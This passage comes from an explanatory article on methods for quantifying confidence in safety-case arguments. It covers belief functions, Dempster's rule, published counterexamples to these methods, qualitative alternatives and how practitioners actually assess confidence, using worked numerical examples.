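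The four authors used the survey results to write guidance on applying the framework, with a wheel slide protection system as the example. This system controls wheel slide when a train brakes, to prevent wheel damage and keep the braking distance short, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*, a catalogue entry for the European standard on this equipment. It eases the brake on a wheel that has started to slide, so a faulty unit could release brakes that the train needs. The example also extends the framework from signalling, the field EN 50129 was written for, to braking.

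An invented example shows how the general and project-specific judgements combine. Suppose experts rate the link from a testing technique to a software safety objective as "acceptable, with very high confidence", giving an appropriateness of 0.8. An assessor then examines the supplier's test records and rates them "acceptable, with high confidence", giving a trustworthiness of 0.6. With this technique as the only premise, belief in the objective is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Perfect test records would raise it only to 0.8. To exceed that, the supplier would need another line of evidence or a technique in which experts have more confidence.

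This could help developers adapt a standard's objectives to their own project without lowering the expected level of safety, a problem that *A Framework for Assessing Safety Argumentation Confidence* raised in 2016. A supplier who wants to replace one recommended technique with another could compare the confidence each provides. A regulator could see which technique contributes least to an objective and consider whether the standard should still recommend it.

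The survey does not provide independent evidence that the techniques work. If experts wrote the recommendations because they believed in certain techniques, asking other experts about them will mostly measure how widely the profession shares that belief. The whole profession could be wrong, and a high computed confidence would then reflect that mistake. Testing the belief would require failure records from systems developed with and without each technique, which are hard to gather for equipment that rarely fails dangerously. The railway model still makes an existing judgement explicit and open to challenge, which is useful even if the numbers are only rough.

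### False precision and the 2021 refinement

LAAS-CNRS describes experts' assessments of uncertainty in an argument as often subjective, and gives this as the background to the three-part measure of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The measure lets experts record their doubt more fully, but their assessments are still subjective. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation*, a 2022 paper that Dubois co-wrote, describes the numerical information in such methods as often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs" and outlines a way to do without the numbers.

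Cyra and Górski's scales allow only 21 distinct answers, because the four decisions merge into one when confidence is zero. Such coarse inputs don't justify reporting a computed confidence to four decimal places, such as 0.8572. One remedy is to move each answer by a single step and report the resulting range. In the redundant example from the previous section, a trustworthiness of 0.8 for the tests gave a confidence of 0.857. Changing the trustworthiness to 0.6 or 1 gives a confidence of 0.77 or 0.95. This range is more realistic than the one in a tornado graph, which moves each input to 0 and 1.

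In *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* (2021), Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet refined the approach and aimed to improve how the earlier papers elicited expert opinion. Idmessaoud and colleagues used an improved elicitation model again in 2024. According to Diemert and Weber, experts using the resulting method choose one of five levels for the decision, from fully rejectable to fully acceptable, and one of five for the confidence.

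An odd number of decision levels has the advantage of a midpoint for evenly balanced evidence. On Cyra and Górski's four-level scale, an expert who is sure that the evidence is evenly balanced must choose between "opposable" and "tolerable", and so record a belief of either 0.33 or 0.67. A five-level scale avoids this. But five confidence levels are slightly coarser than six, with steps of 0.25 instead of 0.2 if the values are evenly spaced.

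Answering the additional questions about links also takes time. Diemert and Weber modelled an argument of about 350 nodes, a size based on six published cases. An assessor would have to make 1,716 decisions to set every parameter by hand, or 735 if software supplied sensible defaults for four out of five steps. They estimated that the 735 decisions would take 26 hours.

That estimate assumes, without measurements, that each decision about evidence takes five minutes and each decision about a link takes 30 seconds. Decisions about evidence account for about 22 of the 26 hours, even though there are more decisions about links. Thirty seconds seems short for judging what a false premise would imply about a safety claim. If every decision took five minutes, the total would be about 61 hours. An assessor with less time could use the defaults for most of the argument and question experts carefully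 only about the links that most affect the top claim.

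## When the computed confidence can mislead

An assessor can answer every question carefully and still get a misleading score, because the rules that combine the answers may be flawed. A single worked example rarely exposes such a flaw, since the inventor of a method usually picks the inputs and stops once the result looks reasonable.

### Altering the published examples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway looked for these faults in twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a closely related theory, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they tried to reproduce the inventors' example, then changed it and checked whether the score still made sense. They kept the original weights and rules where possible, so that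 nobody could blame a bad result on misuse.

They found implausible scores for nine of the twelve. One of the nine was a Dempster–Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues, whose example argued that engineers had dealt with each of two hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended the list to 21 hazards and computed three versions:

| Version of the argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
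| Reasonable evidence for every hazard | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Evidence for one hazard undermined | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| As above, but with nineteen other hazards listed as one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

In the second row, the evidence that engineers have eliminated one of the hazards has a belief of 0.05 and a disbelief of 0.90. Belief that the system is safe falls by less than 0.04, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighs it. The third row describes the same system and evidence with the hazards divided differently, and belief falls sharply. How finely an analyst divides the hazards is largely a matter of convention, so it shouldn't decide whether a system passes.

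The hidden evidence is the more dangerous problem in practice. Engineers should find out why a test failed before accepting the result, but they can use a high overall score as an excuse not to investigate.

Cyra and Górski's method fails in the opposite direction. It multiplies the beliefs when a claim needs all its premises. Graydon and Holloway applied it to twenty hazards, with high confidence in the treatment of three and very high confidence or certainty in the treatment of the rest, and it gave very low confidence in the system's safety. They called this implausible, but multiplication is correct if the doubts are independent. For example, twenty independent claims that each have a 95% chance of being true have a 36% chance of all being true.

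Their other complaint is harder to dismiss. The method gave similar scores to a system with small doubts about many hazards and to one with reasonable evidence that a particular hazard remained, so no pass mark could accept one and reject the other.

Reporting disbelief separately helps distinguish cases that would look the same if an assessor reported only belief. Suppose each of twenty hazards has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Belief in the system's safety is then 0.36, with no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.64. Now suppose nineteen hazards have a belief of 1, and the last has a belief of 0.36 and a disbelief of 0.64. Belief in safety is again 0.36, but disbelief is 0.64.

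### What they found in the Toulouse model

The 2015 model of Guiochet and colleagues was one of the twelve methods but not one of the nine. Graydon and Holloway judged that the paper contained no worked example they could replicate, presumably because its case of tests and proof illustrates the formulas rather than a complete safety argument. They therefore had no original to alter and didn't try to build a counterexample, so the model's absence from the nine doesn't show that it would have passed their test.

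They criticised the rule for complementary arguments as incomplete and inconsistent. They called it incomplete because the paper specifies the result only when each premise is either fully believed or not believed at all. The Bayesian network fills in the values in between, so the gap is more in the presentation than in the model.

The paper's general formula multiplies the average weight *v* by (1 − weight) for each premise that fails. For two premises, this matches the paper's table of corner points except when both fail, where the formula gives *v*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) and the table gives 0. With weights of 0.9 and 0.7, the difference is only 0.024. But with two weights of 0.1, the formula gives 0.081 when both premises fail, compared with 0.1 when both hold. Setting the value to 0 by hand when both fail removes the conflict.

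Graydon and Holloway also objected to treating context as a premise. The GSN standard's examples of context include "Control System Definition", which is a document title, and a degree of belief such as 0.9 can't apply to a title. An assessor can instead rate a claim about the document, for instance that it describes the system under review.

Graydon and Holloway's report appeared in May 2016 and its journal version in 2017, so neither covers the rules that Wang, Guiochet, Motet and Schön published in 2019. Readers can still try the same extreme cases on newer methods, as Graydon and Holloway recommend. One method to test is a plain product of beliefs, which is what the 2015 complementary rule becomes for two premises when the weights are 1. The product never exceeds the belief in the weakest premise, so high beliefs about other hazards can't hide a low one. But the result depends heavily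 on how the analyst divides the hazards. Twenty hazards with a belief of 0.8 each give 0.01, but if the analyst lists nineteen of them as one hazard, also with a belief of 0.8, the result is 0.64.

Either figure can be right, depending on the evidence. The doubts accumulate if nineteen separate analyses cover the nineteen hazards. But if one proof covers them all, multiplying counts the same doubt nineteen times, so the assessor should enter the proof's trustworthiness once, as Shafer did with the dog that might have fooled both witnesses.

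A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but it doesn't show that the method does worse than an experienced reviewer working without one. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method might fail in unusual cases and still be accurate on average, but they want its proponents to demonstrate that. They suggest checking whether different assessors get similar scores for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores later have fewer accidents. The sensitivity analysis in *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* addresses none of these, since it examines only the formulas and uses no assessors or accident records.

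### Many items of evidence, and items that conflict

Among other objections, Nešić and colleagues say that Dempster's rule can give unrealistic values when it combines many beliefs. Suppose ten items of evidence each support a claim with a belief of 0.3 and leave 0.7 uncommitted. The claim lacks support only if all ten fail, which has a weight of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so the combined belief is about 0.97. That is reasonable if the ten sources are unrelated, but seldom if they are ten reports from one engineering team.

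They say the 2019 method reduces this problem because it accepts at most two premises per argument, but they doubt whether real safety cases can keep to that limit. According to the 2019 abstract, however, the method has rules for any number of premises. If so, assessors don't have to keep to two premises, but they lose the protection that the limit provided.

Conflicting evidence causes a different problem. In another of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a proof supports the correctness of some software with a belief of 0.95, while a failed test counts against it with a disbelief of 0.95. They were examining a method by Duan and colleagues, which uses a different combination rule from Wang and colleagues' and gave 0.49 each to belief and disbelief. Adding a code inspection that found no problem, with a belief of only 0.6, was then enough to make belief exceed disbelief, by 0.51 to 0.47.

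Under Dempster's rule, belief and disbelief also start at 0.49 each, but the inspection moves them much further. The new item contradicts 60% of the disbelief, so the rule discards that part and rescales the rest, giving a belief of 0.71 and a disbelief of 0.28. This is defensible for independent sources, because the proof and the test had cancelled out and only the inspection was left to decide the matter. It is still alarming as engineering practice, because the test may have exposed a wrong compiler setting, which neither a proof nor an inspection of the source code could reveal, and the team can now report a belief of 0.71 despite the test result.

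The rule fails when one source is certain that the claim is true and another is certain that it is false, because all the weight is then contradictory and the formula divides by zero. If only one of them is certain, its answer overrides everything else. An assessor can avoid both outcomes by never recording complete certainty, and can catch milder cases by checking *K*, the weight of the contradictions, before looking at the final belief. In the example above, *K* is 0.90 for the proof and the test.

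The rule's assumption of independence also fails when several metrics share a dataset or an AI model. Herd and colleagues, who use Subjective Logic, distinguish cumulative fusion for independent evidence from averaging fusion for dependent evidence. The table shows how much this choice can change the result for five metrics that each support a claim with belief 0.6 and uncertainty 0.4.

| Way of combining the five metrics | Belief | Uncertainty |
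|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Averaging fusion | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If a flaw in the dataset would spoil all five metrics, 0.60 is by far the most sensible answer. In most real cases, the metrics share some errors but not others. Herd and colleagues leave these cases to future work and suggest representing the shared source explicitly.

### What it means for a claim to be true

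Nešić and colleagues also complain that none of the earlier methods defines what it means for a claim to be true or to follow from its premises. Experts then supply their own meanings. One may rate "the system is acceptably safe" as a claim about every foreseeable use, and another as a claim about compliance with a standard, so their numbers can't be meaningfully compared or averaged. The 2019 paper contains formal definitions, but according to its abstract they define the confidence measures, which doesn't settle what the claims being rated mean.

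They add that no method states the conditions an argument must meet before anyone calculates confidence in it. A contradictory or ambiguous safety case can therefore receive a normal-looking score. An assessor can easily close this gap by checking the diagram before calculating, without changing the combination rules.

Their own method treats the safety case as if it were translated into a formal language, in which "true" and "follows" have exact meanings, and computes a lower limit for the belief in each conclusion. With a lower limit, the assessor does not have to estimate how likely a conclusion is when some of its premises are false. They consider such estimates difficult at best, and they see a conclusion that still holds when a premise is false as a sign that the argument had more premises than it needed. This reasoning suits complementary arguments but is less convincing for redundant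 ones, where engineers add a second line of evidence because the first might be wrong.

Nešić and colleagues applied their method to Graydon and Holloway's altered examples and reported that the belief values changed as expected. The result is useful, but they had designed the method with those failures in mind.

### Turning each link into logical rules

Yassir Idmessaoud, Didier Dubois and Guiochet took nearly the opposite view of false premises. They compared existing belief-function methods in 2020, refined the Toulouse approach in *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* in 2021, and had developed a full successor to it by 2024. In the successor, they write the relation between premises and conclusion as logical expressions and assign a mass to each.

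For a single premise there are two rules. One is "if the premise is true, the conclusion is true", and the other is "if the premise is false, the conclusion is false". Call their masses *f* and *r*. The conclusion gains belief only when the premise is true and the forward rule holds, and it gains disbelief only when the premise is false and the reverse rule holds:

$$Bel(C) = Bel(P)\,f, \qquad Disb(C) = Disb(P)\,r$$

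Suppose belief in the premise is 0.8, disbelief is 0.1, and *f* is 0.9. If the premise is "tests are conclusive", *r* should be near 0, because poor tests don't make a system unfit. With *r* at 0, the conclusion gets a belief of 0.72, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.28. If the premise is "the designers have dealt with hazard 1", *r* should be near 1, and setting it to 1 raises disbelief in the conclusion to 0.10. When *r* is 0, the belief formula is the same as in the 2015 model, so the newer model includes the older single-premise rule as a special case.

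Nešić and colleagues object that Bayesian networks require an assessor to supply a probability for the conclusion when a premise is false, and that belief in the conclusion can then stay high even after a crucial premise has failed. The belief-function method partly answers this objection. An expert who doesn't know what a false premise would imply can set *r* to 0, and the method counts that ignorance as uncertainty. When the only premise is certainly false, belief in the conclusion is 0 whatever the expert chooses.

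Arguments with several premises can be conjunctive (all are necessary), disjunctive (any one is enough) or a hybrid. Besides the rules for each premise, the assessor rates one rule for when all the premises are true and another for when all are false. The assessor can then express opinions that the 2015 formula couldn't represent, like the expert's view that tests and a proof would justify 0.4 each alone but 0.8 together. Suppose each premise has a forward rule with a mass of 0.4 and the joint rule has a mass of 0.44. If the three rules are independent, they all fail with a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.56, or about 0.2, which leaves a belief of 0.8. A joint rule with a mass of 1 also removes the ceiling that a minor hazard imposed in the 2015 model, because it gives full belief when engineers have dealt with every hazard.

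The successor method requires the assessor to answer more questions. It also still combines the masses as if they came from independent sources, so it has the same difficulty with shared datasets.

### Words instead of numbers

The same three researchers also developed a version without numbers. One motive, given in *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation*, was that the numbers often encode experts' words naively. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, mention another motive, which is that multiplying fractions distorts the result. A chain of ten steps, each with a confidence of 0.9, ends at 0.35 although nobody seriously doubts any step. Ten weak items of redundant evidence have the opposite effect, raising confidence from 0.3 to 0.97, as shown earlier.

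The qualitative version is based on the theory of qualitative capacities, which uses an ordered scale of levels. It replaces multiplication with taking the lower of two levels, and addition with taking the higher. Ten steps rated "high" therefore still combine to "high". The lower-level rule also gives sensible results in both tests described above. One badly supported hazard lowers a complementary argument to its own level, and splitting a hazard into nineteen with the same rating does not change the result.

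But it ignores accumulation even when evidence or doubts do add up. A second independent test rated "medium" doesn't raise a "medium" conclusion, so a team gets no credit for diverse evidence. Likewise, a hundred small doubts count for no more than one. This matters little to an assessor looking for the weakest point in an argument, but it is a serious limitation for one who wants to know whether a large body of modest evidence is enough.

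Diemert and colleagues knew of no reports of the qualitative version being used on real systems. *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning* applies the numerical successor to the certification of products that need robust machine learning. At the start of such a project, the product owner has only a template argument with several possible approaches, some much less mature than others, and the uncertainty assessment is meant to help choose between them. Using the scores to compare options early is safer than using them to approve a finished system, because a misleading score can still be discovered before anyone depends on the product.

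### Newer methods and current practice

Herd and colleagues, like Idmessaoud and colleagues in the successor method, consider what follows if a premise is true and what follows if it is false. They express each answer as an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They combine the premises first and then apply one pair of these opinions to the result, which takes somewhat less effort than also rating the individual links, as Idmessaoud and colleagues do. In their worked example, Herd and colleagues set every "if false" opinion to complete disbelief, which is cautious for a hazard but too harsh for a redundant test.

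The example also shows that a high score can hide missing evidence. Two sub-goals support the claim that engineers have mitigated one of the hazards, but one has no evidence beneath it. The claim still receives a belief of 0.91 when all the existing evidence is fully believed. That is right for redundant support, but a reader who sees only the score won't learn that half of the planned argument is missing.

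In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) argue that practitioners distrust mathematics they can't follow, and that non-experts easily misread a bare confidence figure as a failure rate. They try to make the combination rules readable with a small programming language, also called Certus. An assessor rates evidence with words such as "high", each standing for a range of values without sharp boundaries, and then writes out how the ratings combine, for example that the conclusion is "low" if either premise is "low".

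A rule can be easy to read and still give a misleading result. Certus has a built-in operation that converts its confidence words to scores, from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", and averages them. If one hazard is certainly dealt with and another is not dealt with at all, the average is 3, or "medium", which hides the second hazard. Graydon and Holloway warned about this masking. An assessor can write a stricter rule for such a case, and a reviewer can at least see which rule the assessor chose.

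Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 gives numbers a smaller role. As Diemert and colleagues describe it, the assessor first builds a sound argument and may use subjective probabilities to measure how well the evidence supports it. The assessor also looks for defeaters, specific reasons the argument might be wrong, and must resolve each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. A failed test would remain a defeater until somebody explained it, however strong the rest of the evidence was. The Toulouse method has no equivalent step, though an assessor could add one by refusing to calculate while any such doubt remains open.

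Practitioners mostly assess confidence without calculating it. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real industrial systems. The participants most commonly gained confidence through review by peers or others, searching for defeaters, and comparison against checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. They said the barriers to assessing confidence included the extra work, poor guidance, the subjectivity and interpretation of the results, and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

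The researchers work on defeaters themselves and recruited from their own professional networks, so the sample may overstate how common that technique is. The sample is also too small to show how often anyone uses belief functions. But the participants' worry about trustworthiness matches what Graydon and Holloway concluded eight years earlier from the published examples alone.
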